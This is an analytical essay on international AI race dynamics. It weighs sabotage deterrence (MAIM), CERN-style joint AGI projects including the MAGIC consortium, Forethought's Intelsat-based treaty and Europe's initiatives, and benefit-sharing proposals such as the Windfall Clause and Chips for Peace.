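Nuclear weapons are almost certain to do terrible damage, whereas sabotage may only cause delay, because developers can return to an earlier saved copy of a model, move their work to another site or rebuild. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat of sabotage is credible at all. As Mazarr later summarised their view, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

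Abecassis reports that in two sets of tabletop exercises simulating a race to superintelligence, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other. Both slowed down, but neither stopped. He calls this a limited sample, and people playing a game may be bolder or more timid than governments. Still, the exercises point to an outcome that defenders of MAIM need to take seriously, in which states routinely sabotage each other and keep racing.

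Deterrence theorists distinguish denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from punishment, which threatens retaliation even if the action succeeds. MAIM works mainly by denial. Rehman and his co-authors object that a state whose programme is wrecked loses roughly what it would have lost by giving the programme up, so it might as well try.

Even frequent sabotage may not deter a government that values dominance highly. Suppose a government values dominance at 100, its AI programme costs 5, and a rival's sabotage stops nine in ten such programmes. Going ahead is worth 5 on average (10 − 5), while giving up is worth 0, so the government should go ahead unless sabotage works more than 95 per cent of the time. If the rival also imposes a penalty of 10 whenever it stops a programme, the average falls to −4 and the government should give up.

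So the larger the prize, the less likely denial is to be enough. Abecassis concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which are much more likely to lead to war. He allows that governments are often more averse to risk than a comparison of expected payoffs implies, so leaders who were nearly certain to lose an enormous investment might hold back even if the expected payoff favoured going ahead.

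Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop the programme. A threat aimed specifically at fully automated research gives a developer a reason to choose safer methods, and guarding against sabotage uses up resources. A state that keeps going after repeated warnings also shows its rivals what it intends. They could then "justifiably consider sober next steps", which sound much like punishment.

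### Escalation, and who would attack first

The attacker has to be willing as well as able. Most people today regard training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as outrageous. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike, so Wildeford and Delaney think China could risk nuclear war with a cyberattack alone. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments come to understand what superintelligence would mean, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

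A ladder of responses is supposed to keep the conflict limited. The attacker starts with something small, the developer sees that the threat is serious, and both have time to negotiate. But AI is mixed up with the rest of the economy and the armed forces, and Delaney warns that a government might mistake an attack on its data centres for something much larger than the attacker intended. Rehman and his co-authors predict "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity.

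Hendrycks and Khoja say these complaints are really about races to superintelligence. They argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make states nervous even if no one had written about MAIM, and that agreed procedures would make mistakes less likely. They did not create the danger, but announcing a doctrine of sabotage may not reduce it, because the doctrine also gives each military reason to prepare for such attacks and to expect them.

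It also requires states to leave their projects exposed. Delaney's list of policies for people who want MAIM to work includes building data centres away from cities and military sites and not adopting the highest level of cybersecurity. But a laboratory left open to Chinese intelligence may also be open to criminals and terrorists, and another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy* is to keep dangerous AI out of their hands.

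*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) raises a different doubt. It compares three scenarios in which a state might go to war over AGI and finds that war is unlikely in absolute terms. It also finds that a state would be more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

MAIM depends on the opposite case, in which the trailing country attacks the leader. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the leader has less to fear on the way to AGI than Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest, and the trailing country has more to fear afterwards, which gives it another reason to hurry. The finding concerns open war, though, and a state could turn to covert sabotage long before it considered an invasion or missile strike.

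### What a fast takeoff does to the threat

MAIM works only if an intelligence explosion is neither too slow nor too fast. Delaney points out that if progress is slow, rivals keep up and have no need to attack, but if it is very fast, they may not notice until it is too late. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time. Abecassis thinks the explosion could happen too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond.

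Even a year could leave rivals little time to respond. In Aschenbrenner's illustration of an intelligence explosion, AI becomes 100,000 times more efficient in twelve months. If a rival government needed three months to notice, confirm what was happening and agree on a response, the leader's systems would by then be about 18 times more efficient. At the pace he reports for ordinary progress, they would be about a third more efficient.

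The same arithmetic makes secrecy far more valuable. Hiding three months of progress matters little when progress is slow, but it could decide the outcome during an intelligence explosion. Rehman and his co-authors argue that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could then block any attack. Each side would therefore want to hide the start of its own explosion and would suspect the other of doing the same. The safest course for a nervous rival would be to strike early, before it knew whether an explosion had begun.

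Abecassis would draw the red line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at the concentration of computing power in data centres. These are easier to see and leave more time to respond. But every ambitious AI programme needs them, so a threat against them would hold up advanced AI in general, including much that people want from it. He compares MAIM with the international moratorium that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, proposed in 2023, which its members would enforce, if necessary, by bombing a rogue data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja say that inspections could support earlier red lines too, so the two sides are closer on this than their titles suggest.

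Mazarr, by contrast, expects superintelligence to come through many small steps rather than a sudden leap, arriving in some fields years before others, with no single moment when anyone could gain total dominance. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each country disperses and protects its own and keeps up with the other. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience first, and want the United States to be able to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes.

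Both RAND proposals are less provocative than MAIM. But a state would also want protected and scattered data centres if it meant to start an intelligence explosion in secret. Mazarr's plan is safest if he is right about the pace of AI, and it is less useful to someone trying to warn a government that he may be wrong.

### A deterrent that advertises the prize

Some opponents of racing see a use for these threats, and *Against racing to AGI* includes "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures" among the alternatives to racing. The argument has an advantage over the shared-risk warning because its subject is familiar to military planners. It also conveys urgency, since nobody would risk a war to stop a technology that was decades away.

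The case that no state would be allowed to win still insists that superintelligence could give its owner total power. Hendrycks and Khoja write of "superweapons" and of a state that could "completely dominate" its rivals. They have to say this, because otherwise states would have no reason to sabotage each other's AI projects. They tell governments not to try to seize the prize, but they agree with the advocates of racing about how valuable it is. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which makes the case to general readers, gives "to maintain strategic advantage" as one purpose of MAIM.

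Believing in the prize may itself be dangerous. In his newsletter *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, highlights Burdette and Demelash's finding that preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The risk is higher still if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Most would call it crazy to keep leaders uninformed, but telling them how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely. MAIM can't avoid this dilemma, because it works only if leaders hold the beliefs that Burdette and Demelash found most dangerous. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to hold these beliefs yet.

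An official can also doubt the deterrent more easily than the prize. The deterrent works only if rivals notice the project in time, are willing to attack it and succeed, and there are serious objections on each point. An official who finds those objections convincing no longer has the reason for restraint but still has the reason to race. Wildeford and Delaney describe how such an official might promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, fortify the data centres and hide the project's progress. They call this risky but point out that it keeps a decisive American victory possible.

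## Joint international development on the CERN model

The threat of sabotage doesn't stop states from wanting superintelligence for themselves. If the leading powers built it together and owned it jointly, none of them could win it at the others' expense. Proponents often call this a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed one in 2017 and was still arguing for it, with safety as its purpose, in *A CERN for AI and the global governance*. Some industry leaders like the idea too. In a Davos interview quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he had always dreamed that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI drew near.

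### How CERN works

Twelve European countries founded CERN by treaty in 1954. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens recall that Europe's physicists were leaving for the United States at the time, and that no European country could match American or Soviet science on its own. By pooling their money, the twelve could build machines that none could have afforded alone.

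About two dozen countries now belong to CERN. Each pays according to its national income, has one vote on the governing council and appoints two delegates, one scientific and one political. All the money is public, which keeps companies from steering the research. Because the founding treaty commits members to paying, CERN can plan decades ahead. Visiting scientists take what they learn back to their home institutions. The treaty also rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them available.

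Seifert, in *All sounds good except when you look*, gives a less official account of the founding, which he calls a patchwork of inferences from about 20 hours of research. It centres on the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi, who turned down a professorship in Chicago in 1946 because the military secrecy there shocked him. The American physicist Isidor Rabi took up Amaldi's plan for a shared accelerator and got UNESCO to back regional laboratories in 1950. Seifert thinks the US government saw the project as a way to tie West Germany to its neighbours and to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, since a laboratory without test reactors would keep Europe's physicists busy with harmless work. Even with American support, almost four and a half years passed between the first public proposal and the last ratification.

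Some features of the CERN model would suit AI well. Frontier AI needs equipment that few countries can afford, the best researchers are scattered, and steady public funding would free them from short-term pressure to sell products.

A joint AI project would not be as open as CERN. CERN can safely publish discoveries such as the Higgs boson because no country can use them as weapons. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. Researchers who visit CERN spread knowledge of physics when they go home, but visitors to an AI project could help a rival catch up. It would also be hard to persuade the United States to accept CERN's rule of one vote per country, because most of the leading AI companies are there, whereas CERN had no such companies to absorb.

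If Seifert is right, CERN's founders also found it easier to cooperate because they had excluded the work most relevant to weapons. A joint AGI project couldn't do that, because the system that designs medicines could also design weapons. Four and a half years of negotiation is also longer than a whole intelligence explosion would take in many forecasts.

### Four projects with the same name

The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use the label. A summary of the catalogue appears in the discussion under *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong. Its author wrote the summary with the help of the AI model Claude, so the details call for some caution, but it distinguishes four things that people mean:

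- a joint project to build frontier models
- an international institute that works on safety and tests models
- a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories
- a programme to keep Europe competitive in computing power

A safety institute could help everyone who is building AI. Chatham House, the London think tank, raises the hope that a body like CERN could allow "depoliticized cooperation" on AI safety. But the countries that used its findings could go on racing. A public counterweight to AI companies would take away some of their power without changing what states want from AI. CLAIRE's *CERN for AI*, a page from a network of European researchers who have campaigned for one since 2018, calls for publicly owned and operated AI infrastructure. Governments could want that whether or not anyone is racing towards superintelligence.

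Only a joint frontier project could remove the prize, and only if it replaced the competing projects. If it operated alongside them, the race would continue with one more competitor.

### Why a country might prefer a share

A simple example shows how both sides could gain from a joint project. Suppose that the winner of a race between the United States and China gets everything and the loser gets nothing. Both governments think a race has a 30 per cent chance of ending in a disaster that leaves nothing for anyone, while a joint project, which could be more careful, has a 10 per cent chance. The United States gives itself an 80 per cent chance of finishing first. Racing is then worth 56 per cent of the prize to it (0.8 × 0.7), and it should accept any share of a joint project above about 62 per cent, because 0.62 × 0.9 is also about 0.56. China, which gives itself a 20 per cent chance, should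 accept anything above about 16 per cent. These minimum shares total about 78 per cent, which leaves about 22 per cent to bargain over.

If the United States is 90 per cent sure of winning and China thinks its own chances are even, they will want shares of 70 and 39 per cent, which add up to more than 100. The danger of the race makes a deal possible, but overconfidence can leave no split that both sides would accept. This is a serious problem in AI, where rivals find it so hard to judge who is ahead.

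The example also treats the prize as money. Governments can divide profits by formula, but control of a superintelligence is much harder to divide. A member with soldiers around the data centre might keep its promise to share until the system worked, then take control of it.

Joint ownership removes the prize only if the states that could win a race join the project, nobody builds a rival system outside it, and the members have agreed how to use the result and can stop one another from seizing it. The main proposals differ most in how they try to meet these conditions.

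### A consortium with a monopoly

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) takes the ban on rival projects furthest. Its proposed consortium would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would outlaw any other training run above a fixed amount of computation. The paper suggests 10²⁴ operations, based on the frontier models of the time. Cloud companies already track the size of their customers' jobs, so governments could order them to refuse the largest ones. To stop anyone from assembling enough chips privately, members would keep a register of advanced chips and refuse to sell them, or the equipment for making them, to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow AI, such as software that reads medical scans or detects fraud, could carry on as before.

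With no competitors, the consortium could work in an order that no company could follow. It would first try to build systems only as capable as existing ones but provably safe. If it succeeded, it would make them slightly more capable, and if it couldn't prove they were safe, it would stop and wait for a scientific breakthrough. *Taking control* (2023) combines the same consortium with a worldwide cap on computing power, for the same reason.

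The site Hausenloy and colleagues propose would not be much like CERN. It would be cut off from the internet and located somewhere neutral, such as Singapore. Scientists there would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives and face prison for leaking. The proposal's precedent is the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak and still kept its purpose secret.

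They acknowledge that centralizing safety research might slow it down, so they would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories with separate scientific leadership. Wide membership makes the ban stronger but creates more chances for a leak, so they would let many countries join the ban but only a few take part in the most sensitive research. All signatories would share in the gains.

Hausenloy and colleagues also accept that their limit on computation would have to fall as algorithms improved. At the ordinary pace of improvement Aschenbrenner estimated, it would have to fall tenfold every two years, but in a fast takeoff that would be far too slow. If the consortium's algorithms leaked after a year of the intelligence explosion he describes, an outsider could do with 10¹⁹ operations what had once taken 10²⁴, and inspectors would be very unlikely to detect a computation that small.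 The limit would be easiest to enforce before the explosion began, when governments would have the least reason to think it necessary.

Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would agree to their proposal. They imagine the United States and a few other countries banning large training runs at home and then turning those bans into a treaty.

### A coalition that grows

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, describes a small coalition of willing companies and countries that would gradually become the leading developer of AI for civilian use. It would start by designing chips and data centres that even a powerful state couldn't break into. Its members would then work together on safety and agree on a plan for going far beyond human intelligence. They would build such systems only after that, and would distribute smaller versions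 around the world.

Security comes first because there is no point in pooling discoveries if they can be stolen. Brundage points out that the biggest AI data centres are insecure and that secure government ones are presumably much smaller. Companies could begin by sharing a power supply and guards while keeping their own chips. Later, the project might divide its algorithmic secrets among different groups of staff so that no single defector could take them all. He admits that dividing them might make the project harder for outsiders to trust. He also warns against too much secrecy, because other countries could mistake a secret project for an attempt to race ahead.

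Brundage gives two practical reasons for merging projects. The best security engineer and the best safety researcher can each help only one developer now, and perhaps not the one with the most powerful system. A merged project would also be so far ahead that it could slow down when it needed to, because small competitors could not catch up even if they ignored safety.

This second reason depends on a very large lead, which is also what makes winning attractive to a government. Brundage wants those who hold that lead to answer to all of humanity. But if the coalition began with American companies and friendly governments, an official in Beijing would have to take that accountability on trust. Brundage thinks the idea's main weakness is the lack of a detailed plan that companies and governments would see as in their interests.

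### The satellite precedent

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) tells the history of a precedent with substantial money at stake, the organisation that built the first worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set it up in 1964. Intelsat launched its first satellite the next year and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

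Members put in capital and received service, a return on their investment and free access to the inventions. Their votes depended on how much they used the system. This gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes at the start, and it was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent however many countries joined. But for 14 kinds of important decision, the United States needed the support of members with another 12.5 per cent, so it could not act without some European votes. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

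The negotiations ended only two years after the American law that authorised the project. The group was small, and it signed an interim agreement that left the hardest questions for later. America's allies accepted American dominance because the United States promised to renegotiate. It kept that promise, and from 1973 no member could have more than 40 per cent of the votes.

The United States had the money and technology to build Intelsat's satellite system alone. It chose partners because it wanted to win over developing countries before the Soviet Union did, and because the telephone company AT&T would otherwise have built a network mainly for rich countries. It kept the United Nations out of the talks partly for fear that the Soviet Union would stall them. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that a leading power will share a valuable technology with its friends, but much weaker evidence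 that rivals will share one with each other, since beating the Soviet Union was one of the reasons for sharing. Intelsat, like CERN, could also leave the most sensitive work to others, because armed forces built their own classified satellites.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author calls work in progress, turns the precedent into a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are included because the world can't make advanced chips without them. Members would need permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations, a limit a thousand times higher than the consortium's. They would also have to show that the model could not automate much of AI research.

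| Holder of equity in "Intelsat for AGI" | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later members, including companies, which would have no votes | 23% |

Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States could take routine decisions alone, but major ones, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and, in the author's fuller version, the consent of two-thirds of the founders. If all the equity carried votes, the nine founders would together have 67 per cent, just over the two-thirds needed.

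The most original parts of the plan are meant to stop the United States from taking over. Half the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold an encrypted piece of the model's weights, and assembling the pieces would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

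These are serious answers to the problem of dividing control, but they protect the members only as long as the switches work and someone notices a takeover in time. The promise to renegotiate is also weaker than Intelsat's was in the 1960s. American voting power in Intelsat fell as other countries caught up, whereas the draft treaty puts off the permanent settlement for up to five years after AGI arrives. If AGI had given one member a decisive advantage by then, that member would have no need to give anything up. Forethought lists as an open question whether anyone could enforce commitments in that case.

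### When a leading power stays outside

Forethought proposes inviting China to join later and leaving Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. It doesn't propose China as a founder because the United States would presumably refuse. It accepts that a coalition of democracies is less likely to include China than a UN-led project, and that China's absence could lead to racing or conflict.

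A coalition without China might make the race worse. Forethought's proposal is for the project to pay for training runs three or even ten times as large as there would otherwise be, so that its lead is big enough to let it pause at dangerous moments. The proposal treats more control over AGI's development as well worth AGI arriving sooner. Chinese leaders would see most of the world's rich democracies combining their chips, money and researchers to build AGI first.

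The plan would give any country that stopped training frontier models some of the profits, access to the project's AI and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that refused would lose all trade related to AI. Whether China would accept would depend on how much it trusted a body in which the United States had most of the votes.

Pooling development also concentrates power. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* points out that if a single nation were about to build AGI, other countries could force it to share by threatening war or threatening to withhold parts for making chips. A consortium would be harder to threaten because it would have more military strength, fewer enemies and perhaps the whole chip supply chain. Joint development would therefore weaken the check that advocates of mutual vulnerability rely on. Forethought replies that a coalition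 is less likely than one country to become a dictatorship, since every member will demand safeguards against the others. That is reasonable for the members but offers little to countries outside the coalition. If the project had a monopoly and its managers became careless, there would also be no other project to compare it with.

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* rejects the whole approach. It argues that a joint project replacing the competing companies would make the world safer, but that the companies' leaders would never agree to merge. It expects that the version governments might fund is a new laboratory two or three generations behind, which would do little for safety. It instead favours a treaty that sets limits now, followed by an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. This position assumes that what AI safety lacks is enforcement and political will. Someone who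 thinks that researchers don't yet know how to control a superintelligence has more reason to want a shared laboratory. Even so, the objection about mergers is hard to answer, as Hassabis's remarks show. When an interviewer asked him to imagine that all the other big companies were willing to pause, he said he thought he would support a pause.

As a warning, the idea of a joint project has the advantage of giving a government that has just learned about the intelligence explosion something to do besides racing. Forethought thinks leaders are more likely to create such a project if they believe an explosion is possible, and suggests making them more aware of that possibility. But the same belief makes threats between countries more plausible, including cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, and Forethought counts such threats among the ways to push the United States into joining. Forethought's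 main argument to Washington is that the plan would let America "entrench its dominance in AI", which presents AI as a prize in order to persuade the leading country to share it.

### The European version

In Europe, "CERN for AI" came to mean a project for European leadership in AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, included the idea in her political guidelines of July 2024. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, responded that September with a report, which it announced under the title *How the "CERN for AI" idea could become Europe's path to global leadership in AI*. The centre's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* raises the prospect of a market share worth trillions of euros.

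The Centre for Future Generations followed with its detailed plan, *Building CERN for AI*, in early 2025. It put the cost at €30 to €35 billion over the first three years. Europe's existing "AI factories", which help start-ups and universities, were far too small for frontier work. Each could spend at most €400 million on computing, enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's best chips, while companies such as OpenAI were building clusters of more than 100,000.

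The institution would work partly like ARPA, the American defence research agency whose programme directors funded outside teams to pursue risky ideas, including work that led to the forerunner of the internet. In-house teams would do research that needed secrecy or a fast exchange of ideas. The Centre wanted these teams to make AI easier to interpret and more reliable, build large systems using the most promising methods, apply those systems to social problems and improve the hardware.

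A board of member countries would have the final say. Two boards of independent experts would advise it, one on whether the work still served the mission and the other on scaling up and deploying systems. The first members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, along with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Others might join later with less access to sensitive technology. The Centre preferred a joint undertaking, a form of partnership that EU law already provides for, because it would be faster than a new treaty like CERN's. Companies would also contribute money, which CERN does not allow.

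Safety was part of the plan from the start, and the Centre hoped that fundamental research on reliability could change the direction of the whole field. But the Centre also required the institution to improve Europe's competitiveness from its first day, and promoted the plan largely on that basis. In *EU needs a CERN moment*, Pataki and Reddel warn that Europe could miss the next technology boom "just like it missed the last one".

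*Cern for AI seen as a positive step* (Research Professional News, 2025) reported that in February 2025 von der Leyen announced €20 billion of EU money for an investment partnership, part of a broader €200 billion from public and private sources. The Commission has since likened its "gigafactories", a series of very large computing centres, to a CERN for AI. Hoos and Irgens object that these have almost nothing in common with CERN, which has its own treaty, a single site and no private money. They don't object to the aim of catching up, though. They call Europe a "technological vassal" of American companies and want a real CERN for AI to restore its independence. The original CERN had a similar purpose, so the Commission could make the comparison about competition without distorting it much.

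By 2026 the talk was mostly about deadlines. In July the Commission invited bids for the gigafactories (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). In September a group that included the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager published a strategy for transformative AI that would give Europe 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030 (Stanciuc, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, 2026). An EU envoy then said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026).

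On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The initiative will set up a research laboratory using public computing power and private investment. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) describes the laboratory as non-profit and reports €800 million in private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion, with work expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027. One purpose is to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese suppliers. The next day, at the close of the Paris conference, President Macron told European leaders that "we can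 win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

A billion euros is about a thirtieth of what the Centre for Future Generations thought a CERN for AI would need in its first three years. The Centre's *Frontier AI initiative*, which assesses an earlier Franco-German plan for a similar non-profit, cites an estimate that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models. The new laboratory is therefore unlikely to start an intelligence explosion before the American companies do. It could still do useful work on reliability, since a non-profit has less reason to rush out products. But it offers very little as an alternative to the race, because neither the United States nor China belongs to it and it does not require anyone to stop building AI.

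Europe might eventually be able to bargain for a place in a joint project with the United States. Forethought suggests that countries outside the United States could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI", after the European aircraft maker that challenged Boeing, unless Washington let them join. Withholding chipmaking equipment would strengthen their position. All producers of the most advanced chips need machines made by the Dutch company ASML, and Forethought's draft treaty gives the Netherlands a founder's seat for that reason.

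## Promises to share the benefits

A country that leads in AI could keep control of its systems and promise other countries a share of what those systems produce. A country that would be safe and prosperous even if it came second has less to gain from taking risks to come first. The leader gives up less under benefit sharing than under joint ownership, but other countries have to believe its promise.

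The idea assumes that developers hurry mainly because of the prize. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a mathematical model of competing laboratories, gives this some support. A laboratory in the model slows down only if the return on waiting is above a "hurdle". In one example the hurdle for a racing laboratory is 8.3 per cent a month, of which the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points and impatience for only a quarter of a point. The rest arises because each laboratory bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. These figures follow from assumptions rather than measurements, but if they are roughly right, a smaller prize would do more to slow a race than greater patience.

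### What a country could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as any effort to "support and accelerate international access" to AI's economic or wider social benefits. The paper, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, sorts the proposals by what would be transferred.

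A country or company can share the resources that go into AI, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train a model. This appeals most to people who want poorer countries to be able to build and regulate AI for themselves. The resources are much less useful on their own, since chips do little for a country without engineers or reliable electricity.

Sharing access to finished systems is easier. Governments can subsidise it, and companies can charge less in poorer countries. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. Access can help those economies grow. It also suits a leading state that wants customers and allies, because the state can usually withdraw access later.

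The remaining option is to share the financial proceeds, through company donations, foreign aid or a global fund that owns shares in AI companies. Recipients can spend the money on whatever they need most, so this option suits people whose main concern is poverty or the loss of jobs to automation. Sharing money does little to help a country develop its own AI.

Most of these motives would make sense even if nobody were racing. Dennis and colleagues add a strategic one, which is that sharing could make losing the race seem less damaging. A state might then do better by cutting its own AI programme and taking a guaranteed share than by entering a race it would probably lose.

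### The Windfall Clause

Under the most detailed proposal for sharing money, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), AI companies would commit in advance to giving away part of any extremely large profits. A longer report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute suggests counting annual profits as a windfall once they reach about 1 per cent of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year.

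The payments work like income tax, with higher rates on higher bands of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion.

| Band, as a share of gross world product | Profit in the band | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
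| Above 10% | $0 | 50% | $0 |

The company would owe $488.12 billion, a little under 10 per cent of its profit.

Such a promise costs little while a windfall is unlikely. For a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning these profits, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, roughly 60 per cent more than the most generous corporate donor gave in 2015. They think this low cost would also make it lawful for American directors to sign, since directors must act in the company's interests. But if the chance rose to 20 per cent, the expected cost would be twenty times as high. Companies that take forecasts of an intelligence explosion seriously therefore have more reason to avoid signing.

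Governments could tax the windfall instead. O'Keefe and colleagues concede this might be better, but a windfall clause needs only the companies' consent and can send money across borders. They hope the clause would make countries' competition for AI's benefits less hostile. They also worry that companies would find loopholes, and admit that the clause alone probably couldn't stop a company determined to break its promise.

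In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add the clause to a model in which companies can develop AI faster by taking less care. Because the winner gives away part of its profit, losing is less bad and companies take more care. They gain most from signing when the competition is most dangerous, and they rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead. Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no company has to give away its profit alone.

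The effect of a promise to share depends on how much the winner gives away and to whom. In the $5 trillion example, the winner keeps nine-tenths of its profit and gives the rest to good causes, which makes losing less bad for a rival company only if it cares about those causes. A donation also wouldn't protect a losing government from a rival's army.

### Trading benefits for restraint

Other proposals offer governments a share of the benefits in return for restraint. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is named after "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech offering to share the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Under the proposal, member countries would regulate their own most advanced AI to prevent catastrophes. They would share its benefits, especially with countries that would otherwise gain little. They would also use export controls and other measures to stop non-members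 from building dangerous systems.

Benefits would compensate members for the cost of regulation, and export controls would keep non-members from undercutting them. The United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain, so they could cut off a member that broke the rules. Recipients might choose cash, training, cheap access to AI models, help adapting them, or computing capacity to run them. O'Keefe wants recipients to lead the drafting of these commitments, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

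He leaves open whether only democracies could join. If China stayed outside, members would share benefits with each other while trying to hold back their main rival, giving it no reason to slow down. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead makes China and the United States essential parties to a worldwide halt. It suggests offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses to encourage them to join.

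*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) considers what Washington could offer a competitor directly. Washington might share AI designed for defence if the competitor stopped its riskiest research and promised not to steal American models. It could also offer money, military protection or a voice in decisions about new systems. To protect its lead, it could limit other countries to models one to three generations old, monitor their use and keep the power to cut off access.

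Justen doubts that ordinary benefits would persuade China to stop building the most advanced AI, because the United States could keep everything once China had given up its programme. He therefore distinguishes benefit sharing from "power-sharing", which changes the balance between giver and recipient. Examples include giving the recipient a model's weights, offensive weapons or a veto over how the leader uses its AI.

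He also notes that such offers could backfire. A country might speed up its AI programme so that the United States would offer more to stop it. Other governments would take a very generous offer as a sign that the United States considers AI the key technology of the future. And a deal meant to secure the American lead could make AI look like a contest.

### How far behind the laggard has to be

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask when a trade of this kind would hold with nobody to enforce it. They model two states, one with more AI knowledge than the other. In each period, each state decides whether to fund research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both states. One discovery will turn out to be transformative AI, but neither state knows which. The first state to make it ends the race and gains in every later period,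 while the other loses.

Ordinary discoveries are valuable too. A state keeps the whole value of a discovery that only it has, but the two states split the value equally once both have it. The leader therefore gives up half the value of each discovery it shares.

Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the deal ends and they go back to competing. The leader gains because it is sure to reach transformative AI first and no longer has to fear the laggard's accidents. The laggard loses its chance of winning but gets a growing stock of tested technology without doing the research.

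In one worked case, both sides accept the bargain only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good enough chance of overtaking. With a gap of three or more, the leader will probably win anyway, so it would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

A large gap isn't always a problem. If ordinary AI advances are worth little, a laggard that falls far enough behind may give up. The gap has to be moderate when a great deal depends on reaching transformative AI first and ordinary advances are valuable enough that the laggard will keep researching however far behind it is.

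High stakes can make a leader more willing to share. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 in their model, the laggard would accept a deal however large the gap between them, but the leader would no longer offer one. The leader shares because it fears being overtaken, so describing AI as a smaller prize may not always make cooperation easier, since it could also remove the leader's reason to share.

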